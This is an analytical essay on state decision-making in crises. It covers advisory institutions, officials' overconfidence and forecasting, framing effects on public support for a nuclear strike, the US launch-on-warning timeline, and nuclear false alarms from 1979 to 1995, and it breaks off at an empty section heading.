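Mastro admires Jost's book but thinks it makes information look too clear. In its case studies, leaders go wrong because they lack something that officials know. But officials often don't know either, and two agencies can read the same reports in opposite ways. A leader may also misread an accurate report, because people fit new facts into what they already believe. She cites Keren Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders judge a rival's intentions largely from personal impressions, while intelligence agencies look at things such as weapons. Bringing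 leaders and agencies together doesn't guarantee that either will persuade the other.

These objections limit how much integration can achieve, but they don't explain away the pattern Jost found. Her point about time is harder to answer. It is unclear which institutions gather information fastest, or how much information is enough. Letting agencies check one another also takes time that a leader may not have.

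### Why leaders reject good advice systems

Jost argues that many leaders do without integrated institutions, even if these work better, because officials who know enough to inform a leader well also know enough to do harm. They can leak information, side with rivals, argue against the leader in public or, in some countries, stage a coup. Leaders who fear their officials therefore keep them apart in silos or shut them out. A leader who cares mainly about domestic politics loses little by shutting them out, but one who faces serious foreign threats needs some of what officials know and so tends to choose silos.

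Suppose integrated institutions would cut a ruler's yearly risk of a ruinous war from 2% to 1% but raise his risk of a coup from 1% to 3%. If either would end his rule, his yearly risk of losing power is about 3% with siloed institutions and 4% with integrated ones. If he only wants to stay in power, he will choose silos whether the war would kill ten thousand people or a hundred million. Higher stakes for the country would change his choice only if he also cares about the dead or expects to lose more than his office.

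Pakistan and India both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, so a miscalculation in the Kargil conflict the next year could have been catastrophic. Pakistan's prime ministers still kept institutions siloed because they feared the army. Siloing them didn't save Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, whom the army overthrew a few months after Kargil.

Democratic leaders face a milder version of the same choice. President Eisenhower used the National Security Council, which brings together the main foreign and defence policy officials, as a regular forum for debate. President Johnson, who worried about dissent and cared most about his domestic programme, moved the important discussions on Vietnam to informal Tuesday lunches with a few advisers. Mastro thinks President Trump's domestic focus and distrust of officials also fit Jost's account of leaders who choose fragmented institutions.

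This is a serious problem for anyone trying to improve state decisions by giving leaders better advice, because the leaders who most need the advice may have good reasons of their own to refuse it.

### Multiple advocacy and devil's advocates

The best-known remedy is multiple advocacy, which the political scientist Alexander George proposed in 1972. Advisers who disagree argue their cases in front of the leader, and a neutral official makes sure each has enough information, staff and time to be heard. Integrated institutions do something similar, so Jost's results give multiple advocacy some indirect support.

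Experiments support parts of Janis's groupthink theory. In the studies that Esser reviewed, groups with directive leaders generally brought up fewer facts and fewer solutions, and when such leaders stated a preference early, the group tended to go along with it. A leader who wants real advice should probably speak last. Kennedy stayed away from some ExComm meetings to avoid swaying the group. Holding members accountable for the decision also helped, since they found it harder to agree and took fewer risks. Breaking up close-knit teams looks less promising, because Esser found little support for Janis's idea that they decide worse, and Schafer and Crichlow recommend balancing cohesion with dissent.

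The findings on leaders' personalities conflict. Schafer and Crichlow concluded that confident leaders with a high need for power tend to get better results. In an experiment that Esser describes, groups whose leaders had a high need for power shared fewer facts and considered fewer proposals. Such leaders may be better at getting a policy carried out even though they are worse at finding out whether it is a good one.

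A devil's advocate is someone whose job is to argue against the favoured option. The role is easy to arrange, but everyone knows that the advocate is only doing a job. President Johnson's colleagues came to treat George Ball, a senior diplomat who sincerely opposed escalation in Vietnam, as the house devil's advocate, which made him easier to hear out and ignore. Israel set up a devil's advocate unit in its military intelligence after the surprise attack of 1973, but Hamas still surprised the country in 2023. One failure in fifty years doesn't prove that the unit was useless, but there is much better evidence for letting knowledgeable agencies that actually disagree challenge one another.

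### Have institutions changed since 1914 and 1939?

States' formal arrangements for making decisions have changed since before the world wars, although Whittlestone's argument began from the premise that states still decide much as they did then. In 1914 Germany had no council in which its chancellor, diplomats and generals regularly examined war plans together. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, apparently learned only at the end of July that the army's plan required it to attack the Belgian city of Liège almost at once. In 1939 Germany's cabinet had not met for more than a year. Britain was better organised, with a Committee of Imperial Defence that dated from 1902, but Tetlock and colleagues still classed Neville Chamberlain's decisions to appease Hitler as groupthink.

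The United States created its National Security Council in 1947. India followed in the late 1990s, Britain in 2010, Japan in 2013 and Germany in 2025, when it replaced an older and narrower committee. These councils can improve decisions in a crisis. Mastro reports that India's council helped the country avoid missteps in its 2001–2002 crisis with Pakistan, whereas Nehru had pushed defence officials aside before the 1962 war with China.

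The premise is only partly right, because a leader can ignore a council as easily as create one. Eisenhower and Johnson had the same council by law but used it very differently, and China's advice system was worse in 1969 than in 1962. Jost's data show that institutions can improve or worsen quickly, so a reform that improves decisions under one leader may be gone under the next, perhaps when it is needed. The data begin in 1946, so they can't show whether the average state has improved since the world wars.

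### Success for one state and risk for everyone

All these studies mainly measure whether a state got what it wanted, which may not make the world safer. The missile crisis counts as an American success, but Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war at between one in three and even. If he was close to right, he took an enormous risk with other people's lives, and a score based on the outcome doesn't reflect that risk.

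Herek and colleagues and Schafer and Crichlow also rated each decision's effect on international conflict, and found that better decision processes went with less conflict. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022), which covers all the American cases in a large database of crises, reports that the structure of the president's advisers helped shape how much violence the United States used, even after allowing for differences in power and setting. In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) studied India's dealings with China in 1962 and Pakistan in 1965. They argue that when a state's agencies communicate badly with one another, other governments receive garbled signals from the state. Clearer signals can also help a state's rivals, because they make either side less likely to start a war by mistake.

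No one has been able to test any of this on a catastrophe. George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, noted that every diplomatic confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union had ended without a shooting war, and nuclear powers have still never used nuclear weapons on one another. The closest cases are the border clashes of 1969 and the fighting at Kargil, when badly advised leaders attacked nuclear-armed neighbours and expected them, or the rest of the world, to tolerate it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often poor advice would lead to nuclear war, but they show that the risk of such a war doesn't always stop leaders from making this kind of mistake.

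## Errors of judgement among officials and groups

Good channels bring a leader what officials believe, which helps only if the officials are roughly right and know how confident to be. The largest test of officials' judgement in this sense is *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), for which the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 national security officials between 2015 and 2023. They came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners and were studying at four military education programmes in North America and Europe. About three quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes over 90% took part, so the sample wasn't limited to people who like forecasting.

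Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Together the officials made 63,130 judgements, most in percentages and some in words.

The officials were far too sure of themselves. When they answered in numbers, statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they gave 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Those who answered in words did no better, since almost a third of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. All 19 classes were overconfident, and 775 members of the public who took one of the surveys online were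 overconfident to roughly the same degree.

Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), averaged over all of a person's answers. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 75% to a true statement scores (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625 on that answer. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and guessing at random scored about 0.335 on average. The average official scored 0.280. Sixty-eight percent of officials would have done better by answering 50% every time, and 16% by guessing at random.

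The officials did know something, because the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores. If an official assigns a 90% chance to each of 100 statements and 57 are true, her score is 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.35. Had she said 57% each time, she would have scored 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by always saying 50%. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

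The harm from overconfidence depends on the action threshold, the probability above which acting is worthwhile. An adviser might say a threat is 90% likely when the right figure is 57%. If the threshold is 10%, the error doesn't change the decision. If the only useful response is a war with a threshold of 70%, the error leads to a war that a calibrated estimate would have prevented. Overconfidence also causes misses. An adviser who says 10% when the right figure is 32% will persuade a leader with a threshold of 20% to wait.

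### Believing whatever is on the table

The officials' errors were larger for statements they thought likely than for those they thought unlikely. The wording of the statements might have caused this, so Friedman ran an experiment with pairs of opposite statements. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions, they added up to 110% on average, and the total was above 100% for 244 of the questions. People may find it easier to imagine why a statement is true than why it is false, or they may tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

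Friedman calls this a bias toward false positives, by which he means believing statements that are false. It can lead officials to raise a false alarm or to miss a threat, depending on the question they have to answer. An official judging whether a rival is preparing an attack will lean towards yes, but so will one judging whether deterrence is working, who may then miss the same attack. It helps to divide the probability among several explanations. With Iraq's aluminium tubes, analysts could have estimated the chances that they were for centrifuges, rockets or anything else together, and made the three estimates add up to 100%.

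Officials put less effort into a survey than into a real decision, and these officials were told not to look anything up, so the results measure their first guesses. Friedman replies that first guesses influence later analysis, and that leaders often have nothing else to rely on. He cites the Bush administration's unchecked assumption that Iraq would be easy to stabilise.

Friedman's advice is harder to apply to catastrophes. He recommends that officials treat something they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%, and something they think unlikely as closer to 40% than 10%. This works for a survey in which a large share of the statements are true. But an analyst who put the chance of a nuclear attack at 40% every week would almost always be badly wrong. For rare events, it makes more sense to move an estimate towards how often such events happen, if that is known.

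### What two minutes of training did

Friedman also tried to reduce the overconfidence. Before starting the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a short explanation, with a chart of results, that earlier classes had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better with less certainty. They spent an average of two minutes on it. Their mean Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 officials who had not read it, an improvement of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

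About 91% of the improvement came from greater caution. The officials hadn't learned anything new about the world, and their score of 0.274 was still worse than they would have got by answering 50% to every question. But few other uses of two minutes of an official's time are likely to do as much good.

Nobody knows how long the effect lasts, because the officials took the survey straight after reading the explanation. Friedman suggests testing people repeatedly to distinguish lasting skill from the effect of a brief reminder. Warnings about bias can also backfire. The political scientist Jonathan Renshon told Hodder (2007, *Willing to War*) about an experiment in which making people more aware of the fundamental attribution error made it stronger. This error is the habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances.

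### Canadian analysts were not sure enough

Intelligence analysts doing their real jobs made the opposite mistake and were underconfident. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave numerical probabilities in internal drafts, and outside experts later judged what had happened. In 94% of cases, the analysts had put the probability above 50% for something that happened or below 50% for something that didn't. Their average Brier score was 0.074. They were especially underconfident about hard questions and about those that mattered most to policymakers.

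The Canadian analysts' score isn't directly comparable with that of Friedman's officials. The analysts were specialists writing about their own regions, and some of their forecasts were fairly safe, such as one that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous, but counting those as partly right or unknown raised the score only to 0.090. They doubt that easy questions explain the analysts' underconfidence, since it was greater on hard ones.

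They think accountability is a better explanation. A manager reviewed each forecast, colleagues often commented on it, and the analyst might have to defend it to sceptical readers. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) examined a larger set of forecasts from intelligence reports, this time expressed in words, and again found very good calibration with some underconfidence. American evidence is less encouraging. As Friedman recounts, Nicholas Miller found that US estimates on the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first and then improved, while Stastny and Lehner found 99 American forecasts poorly calibrated overall.

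An agency's reviewed forecasts can be much better than its officials' first guesses. Leaders who ignore their agencies, as Mao did in 1969, rely on guesses that no one has reviewed.

Underconfidence is fairly easy to correct if it is stable. When Mandel and Barnes moved the Canadian forecasts towards certainty, the average gap between stated probabilities and outcomes fell from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Their correction also turned every forecast of 10% into 0%, which was right on average but would be reckless for a danger that a state should act on even if its probability is only 0.1%.

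This problem barely affects the Brier score. If an event's true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Forecasting 0% when the true probability is 1% adds only 0.0001 to the expected score, while forecasting 90% when it is 57% adds 0.109, about a thousand times as much. An agency that trained and promoted analysts on their Brier scores would give them almost no reason to distinguish a 1% risk of catastrophe from no risk.

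### How the choice of options changes support for a nuclear strike

A leader with accurate probabilities can still compare options badly. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson, McDermott and colleagues, Texas National Security Review, June 2026) tested this on 2,957 American adults. Participants read a mock news article about a war that Iran had started and the United States was expected to win on the ground. They chose between continuing the ground war and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. In most versions, the bomb would prevent all further American military deaths.

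The experimenters varied the number of American troops expected to die in the ground war. About one person in seven preferred the strike when the article gave no number, and more than a fifth did when it gave 100. When it gave 40,000, support reached 50% for a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and 35.9% for one that would kill 2 million. People who held at least five of eight punitive views, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as those who held one or none.

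None of this need be an error, because someone who cares much more about American soldiers than about Iranian civilians is choosing according to her aims, however repellent others find them. A better sign of poor judgement is that the number of civilian deaths had so little effect on support for a strike. Each person at first saw only one of the two strikes. Overall, 31.6% supported the strike that would kill 100,000 people, and 27.6% supported the one that would kill twenty times as many.

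Slovic and colleagues attribute this to "psychic numbing", in which feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims. People find both 100,000 deaths and 2 million deaths horrifying when they consider each number alone, but 100,000 looks much better when they compare the two. So the experimenters then offered everyone a choice between the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger strike.

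| Strike shown first | Support for that strike | Support for either strike once both were available |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 32.2% |
| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 40.0% |

Among people who first saw only the larger strike and were then offered the smaller one, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose by more than 12 points. Most supporters of the larger strike switched to the smaller one, as did 169 people who had preferred the ground war. One participant wrote that the smaller strike was "kind of like a bargain".

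Part of that rise reflects consistent preferences. A person willing to kill 100,000 civilians to save American troops, but not 2 million, would reject the larger strike and then accept the smaller one without changing her mind. Comparing the two groups separates this from a real distortion. By the end both groups had the same three options, yet support was 32.2% in one and 40.0% in the other, a difference unlikely to be due to chance with over 1,200 people in each group. Roughly 8 of the 12 points therefore seem to come from having seen the worse option first, and the rest could come from people who simply wanted a less deadly option.

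A president's advisers decide which options to present and in what order, so an adviser who opened with an enormous strike could make a smaller one look moderate, perhaps without intending to. Slovic and colleagues recommend that every list of nuclear options include a genuine non-nuclear one. Their experiment suggests that including one isn't enough, since the ground war was available throughout.

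### Whether leaders would choose like an online sample

These percentages are weak evidence of how often a president would order a strike. The participants received a modest payment, and their answers had no consequences. A president would hear from generals and diplomats, worry about retaliation and allies, and have to live with the result. A virtual-reality simulation of a launch decision, discussed with nuclear warning below, comes closer to that pressure. Half of the participants would have used a nuclear weapon to avoid 40,000 deaths, but presidents used none in Korea, where the United States lost more than 36,000 troops, or in Vietnam, where it lost more than 58,000.

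Leaders may still share the public's underlying habits of mind. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both ordinary people and elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. The treatments' effects on the two groups differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons. This result held up in many of the checks in Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. But samples of elites are usually small, so a real difference can fail to reach significance. Friedman's survey is firmer evidence for one shared bias, because it covered a large sample of officials and found them about as overconfident as the public.

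### Groups do not reliably correct hawkish biases

Daniel Post, who co-wrote the nuclear study, used to advise the American military command responsible for nuclear strikes. He told NTI's *Risky Business* that when time allows, a president should have to consult the cabinet, military advisers and the National Security Council before using nuclear weapons first. Many people would expect such a group to be calmer than one person.

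Kertzer, Holmes, LeVeck and Wayne (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making*, tested this with three large online experiments. They chose three biases that tend to make people more warlike:

- People take greater risks when they are losing, as gamblers do when they double their bets.
- They assume that an action that hurt them was deliberate, and do so more readily the more it hurt.
- They think less of a proposal because the other side made it, even if they would have been happy to make it themselves.

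Groups showed all three biases about as strongly as individuals did, with no significant difference between groups that had a leader and groups that decided as equals. Diverse groups were as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?* (2022), Kertzer added that groups may take even greater risks than individuals when they face a loss. He suggested that Vladimir Putin might escalate in Ukraine because the invasion had gone worse than Putin expected, and doubted that a committee would have been more careful.

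Discussion can cancel errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that everyone shares. If the true chance of success is 50% and three advisers estimate 40%, 50% and 60%, their average is right. If all three are also 20 points too optimistic, they say 60%, 70% and 80%, and their average is 20 points too high. Groupthink makes this worse, but a group can fail this way without any pressure to agree.

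These findings don't contradict Jost's results on integrated institutions, because a diplomat in a cabinet may know something the generals don't, while members of an online group don't bring years of reports from a foreign ministry or an army. Post's proposal would probably help most where an adviser has such knowledge or can refuse to go along, and less where everyone in the room is equally angry about the same lost battle.

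### What forecasting tournaments achieved

Groups have done better at forecasting. The US intelligence agencies' research arm ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which university teams competed to predict political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was led by Philip Tetlock and others, and it recruited thousands of volunteers and collected nearly a million forecasts. People who worked in teams were about 10% more accurate than people who worked alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*, and training in probability also helped. The training took about an hour, and the organisers assigned people to it at random, so the gain was not due to keener people choosing to train.

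Forecasting skill was also fairly stable. Those who did well in one period usually did well in the next, and the organisers had the best of them, the "superforecasters", work together. The volunteers as a whole were only moderately overconfident. Friedman notes that events they rated 95% likely happened about 85% of the time, while statements his officials rated 95% likely were true 62% of the time. The volunteers had easier conditions, since they could look things up and revise their forecasts until a question closed.

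The tournament teams had two advantages over Kertzer's groups, because their members could find and share different facts and regularly learned how accurate they had been. A cabinet in a crisis can also draw on different facts if its institutions work well, but it almost never gets regular feedback on its accuracy.

Most of the questions closed within a year. The volunteers answered 199 of them in the first two years, which is enough to rank forecasters but far too few to check a probability of 0.1%. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Neither result shows that anyone can forecast the first engineered pandemic.

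### How far governments have adopted these methods

Governments have adopted the language of probability more readily than they have checked their forecasts against what happened. American agencies now recommend a standard list of terms, from "remote" to "almost certainly", partly because vague words have caused trouble. In 1961 the officers who reviewed the Bay of Pigs plan for the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it had about a 30% chance of success. But they wrote that it had "a fair chance", and President Kennedy took this to mean good odds.

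Intelligence organisations seldom record how accurate their forecasts are. Mandel and Barnes say this is because analysts rarely use numbers, nobody routinely records outcomes, and some people may fear what the records would show. Even the Canadian division they studied removed the numbers from its finished reports. Friedman adds that American agencies have resisted collecting such data for fear of exposing analysts to excessive criticism. Every class he surveyed said feedback on their accuracy was new to them.

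The main American experiment was a prediction market in which officials with security clearances bet on future events from 2010 to 2020. Stastny and Lehner reported that the market was more accurate than the agencies' ordinary reports. Because the reports mostly lacked numbers, they had analysts read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* objects that these estimates closely followed the analysts' own opinions, so they may not have measured the reports' accuracy. The analysts' personal forecasts were as accurate as the market, and slightly more accurate once they had read the reports. After years of use, the agencies still couldn't be sure that the market was more accurate than their reports, because most of the reports' forecasts weren't written in a form that could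 be scored.

Structured analytic techniques have spread much further. Analysts who use them write down steps they would otherwise take in their heads. In the best-known technique, analysis of competing hypotheses, an analyst lists every plausible explanation, compares each piece of evidence with all of them, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. After the intelligence failure over Iraq, Congress required American agencies to have someone examine alternative explanations. Friedman says that rank-and-file analysts now use structured techniques widely, but that it would be highly unusual for a president's senior advisers to use them.

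The agencies adopted many of these techniques before anyone had tested whether they work. When Mandel and other colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses with intelligence analysts in 2018, those who used it were no more accurate than those who didn't. Writing out the reasoning may still be useful because it lets a colleague find the weak step, but it's a poor substitute for checking forecasts against events.

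### More accurate forecasts and better decisions

A more accurate forecast, like an inspection, improves a decision only if it changes what the leader does. Suppose an invasion is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 60%, and the true chance is 57%. Training lowers an overconfident adviser's estimate from 90% to 80%. This cuts the part of her expected Brier score that comes from miscalibration by about half, from 0.109 to 0.053, but the leader still invades. If training instead lowered an adviser's estimate from 61% to 59%, her score would barely improve, but the leader would not invade.

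In a 2017 experiment, Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser gave national security officials proposals that stated the chances of success in either words or numbers. Officials who saw numbers were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather information first. This suggests that a small change in how analysts write can make officials more careful. But using numbers made officials more overconfident when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, and all the proposals were hypothetical.

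There is much less evidence about how forecasts affect real decisions. Friedman, Mandel and Barnes, and the Good Judgment Project all measured the accuracy of forecasts, but not whether they changed what governments did. Leaders can disregard an accurate forecast, as President Johnson did with the war games on Vietnam. A government could learn more by adding numerical forecasts to a random half of its routine briefings, on matters such as aid or evacuating embassies, and recording what ministers decided.

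Better forecasts would address only some of the causes of war. Hodder quotes Renshon, who has argued that biases favour hawks, as saying that biases are not the main explanation for decisions to go to war. Renshon also lists values, ideology and material constraints as causes. A leader who attacks for one of those reasons may have estimated the risks correctly and accepted them.

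## Deciding on a nuclear attack warning in minutes

Most remedies for bad advice and overconfidence take time, but an American president who hears that missiles are on their way has only minutes to respond. The time pressure comes from launch on warning, the option of firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. Without that option, a president could wait to see whether any warheads exploded.

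### The American launch sequence

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, and he doesn't have to consult anyone first. This power is called sole authority. The table is based on *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), in which Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, worked out how the minutes would pass if Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States.

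| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD (the joint US–Canadian warning command) and Strategic Command (which runs the nuclear forces) report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers call the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses |
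| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in flight |
| 10–17 | The president decides |
| 17–20 | The president gives the order and proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order to launch crews |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

The president therefore gets a briefing of about one minute and then has up to seven minutes to decide. The radar data arrive during those seven minutes, so a president who decides early relies on satellite data alone. A missile from a submarine near the coast would leave even less time. In October 1979 a radar wrongly indicated such a missile off Oregon, and the White House aide William Odom, woken at four in the morning, wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's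 *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

The president would normally choose from a book of prepared strikes. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reports that officials simplified the book after President Carter complained that it was too dense, and that a former military aide compared the result to a Denny's breakfast menu. Planners can put together a new small strike fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons. The president can also do nothing until the warheads land. Once he gives an order, very little can stop it. Five crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two of them can launch the whole squadron even if the other three refuse. Nobody can recall a missile after launch.

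The president may have to decide without most of his advisers. In exercises and real alerts over the past decade, some of them about North Korean missiles, the call often failed to reach key advisers in time, according to Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Even a country with well-integrated institutions may have only one adviser on the line when its leader has to decide.

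Much less is known about Russia. National Security Archive (2019) describes Soviet nuclear strategy as largely undocumented, but the available evidence suggests that Soviet officials at first thought their warning sensors were too poor for a quick launch, then accepted the idea as the sensors improved. In October 2018 President Putin said that Russia would strike back once its warning system had established that missiles were heading for Russian territory, a step he said took a few seconds. Russia's published doctrine also lists reliable data on a missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

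The Soviet Union also built a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. If nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil and the leaders went silent, a few officers in a bunker could use it to send launch orders to the missiles, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Perimeter may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who expected retaliation even if they were killed had less reason to rush. It is unclear how far the system has changed since the early 1990s.

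### How much an alarm should change the president's mind

Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Suppose the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. In 100 million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them and give about 10,000 false alarms. Since 99 of roughly 10,100 alarms would be real, an alarm would mean about a 1% chance of attack.

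If the two countries were instead in a severe crisis, the chance of attack that day might be 1 in 1,000. In 100 million such days, the sensor would detect 99,000 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean a 91% chance of attack. The sensor is as accurate as before, and the difference comes entirely from how likely the president thought an attack was before the alarm. That estimate is a judgement about a rival's intentions, and Friedman's survey suggests that officials are far too confident in such judgements.

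On the calm day, an alarm from a second, independent sensor that is just as good would raise the probability of an attack from 1% to about 99%. This is why the United States checks data from satellites, which detect heat, against data from radars, which detect the missiles themselves.

The 99% figure depends on the two sensors failing independently. If one false alarm in ten came from a fault that sets off both sensors, such as an error in a computer that processes their data, two alarms on a calm day would mean only a 9% chance of attack. If every false alarm came from a shared fault, the second alarm would leave the chance at 1%.

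It is also evidence when a second sensor detects nothing. On the calm day, this would lower the probability of an attack from 1% to about 0.01%, and everyone could stand down. On the crisis day, it would lower the probability only from 91% to 9%, which a president might find very hard to ignore.

Even 99% confidence that an attack is real might not justify a launch. Firing American missiles would not stop the Russian warheads already in flight. It would mainly keep the land-based missiles from being destroyed on the ground, whereas firing them on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. If that war would be 50 times as bad as losing the missiles, a launch is justified only when the probability of a real attack is at least 98%. The threshold is lower if a prompt strike would also destroy weapons that Russia had held back, but Odom doubted this in 1979 and argued that the missiles would hit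 "empty Soviet silos".

### False alarms between 1979 and 1995

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD showed a massive Soviet attack. Software that simulated such an attack had got into the live display, and NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, notes that the same attack appeared at four command posts. An officer who called the other three posts would have received false confirmation from all of them, because all four displays relied on the same computer.

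Satellite and radar data showed that the alarm was false. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the incident in a memo for President Carter, attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*. The display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars were working normally and detected none. Officers noticed such inconsistencies within about a minute, and an emergency conference judged the alarm false in less than six. By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

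Accounts differ on how the military responded to the alarm. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, while Wright says that bomber crews went to their planes. According to a later National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which contradicts Brown. Brown wrote his memo in the same month as the alarm, but he was defending his own department's system.

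On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced zeros with twos in NORAD's routine messages, so that "000" missiles became "002" and then "200". Bomber crews started their engines, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. Satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert. The fault recurred three days later. Some bomber crews again started their engines, but officers contained the alarm before it reached an emergency conference, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

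In the best-known story from these months, Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Brzezinski had not woken his wife, because he thought everyone would be dead within half an hour. Robert Gates, who worked with him, told this story in his memoirs. The Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980, and the figure of 2,200 fits the June fault rather well.

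Sensors that work properly can also cause an alarm. In March 1980 they detected Soviet missiles launched from near the Kuril Islands, and the possible path of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear that both missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

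The Soviet false alarm of September 1983 was probably more dangerous. A new satellite system reported a handful of American missiles, apparently because it mistook sunlight on clouds for rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he didn't trust the new system and that a real attack was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. Soviet ground radars then detected nothing. Petrov's superiors would have had to make any decision to launch, and most of what we know about that night comes from his own recollections, so The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes too far in claiming that only his doubts stopped a retaliatory launch. But the alarm came at a very tense time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and a secret American review later concluded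 that Soviet leaders had believed the United States might be preparing a first strike.

In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise off Norway that looked like a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The alert ended within minutes, when the radars showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. This account rests on Yeltsin's remark and later interviews, not on Russian records, and some specialists doubt that he came close to ordering anything.

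### A sound system or good luck

Brown told Carter that the November 1979 error showed the warning system to be "fundamentally sound", because people and cross-checks had caught it quickly. After the alarms of May and June 1980, he called the situation "very serious" and warned Carter that a different fault might one day cause another false alarm. He still thought that human safeguards would prevent any irreversible step. Defenders of land-based missiles take a similar view today. One, writing in Warrior Maven, cites an October 1980 Senate report as evidence that the alarms did not bring the country close to war.

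The political scientist Scott Sagan is less reassured. He thinks officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when the fault lay in the design of the whole system, and that the same false alarms could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser at the time, complained of "complacency" about false alerts.

Like the absence of nuclear war since 1945, the peaceful endings prove little on their own. Looking at what stopped each alarm is more useful. In the American cases, a cross-check that engineers had designed for the purpose worked within minutes, and on a calm day it would probably work again. The 1983 outcome looks much more like luck, because the first check was one officer's scepticism about his own equipment, and another officer might have passed the warning up the chain.

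None of the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened during an acute confrontation with Moscow. There were false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, but launch on warning didn't enter American war plans until the late 1970s. So these cases provide little evidence about the most dangerous combination, a false alarm during a severe crisis between two countries that are both ready to launch within minutes.

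### The Nuclear Biscuit study

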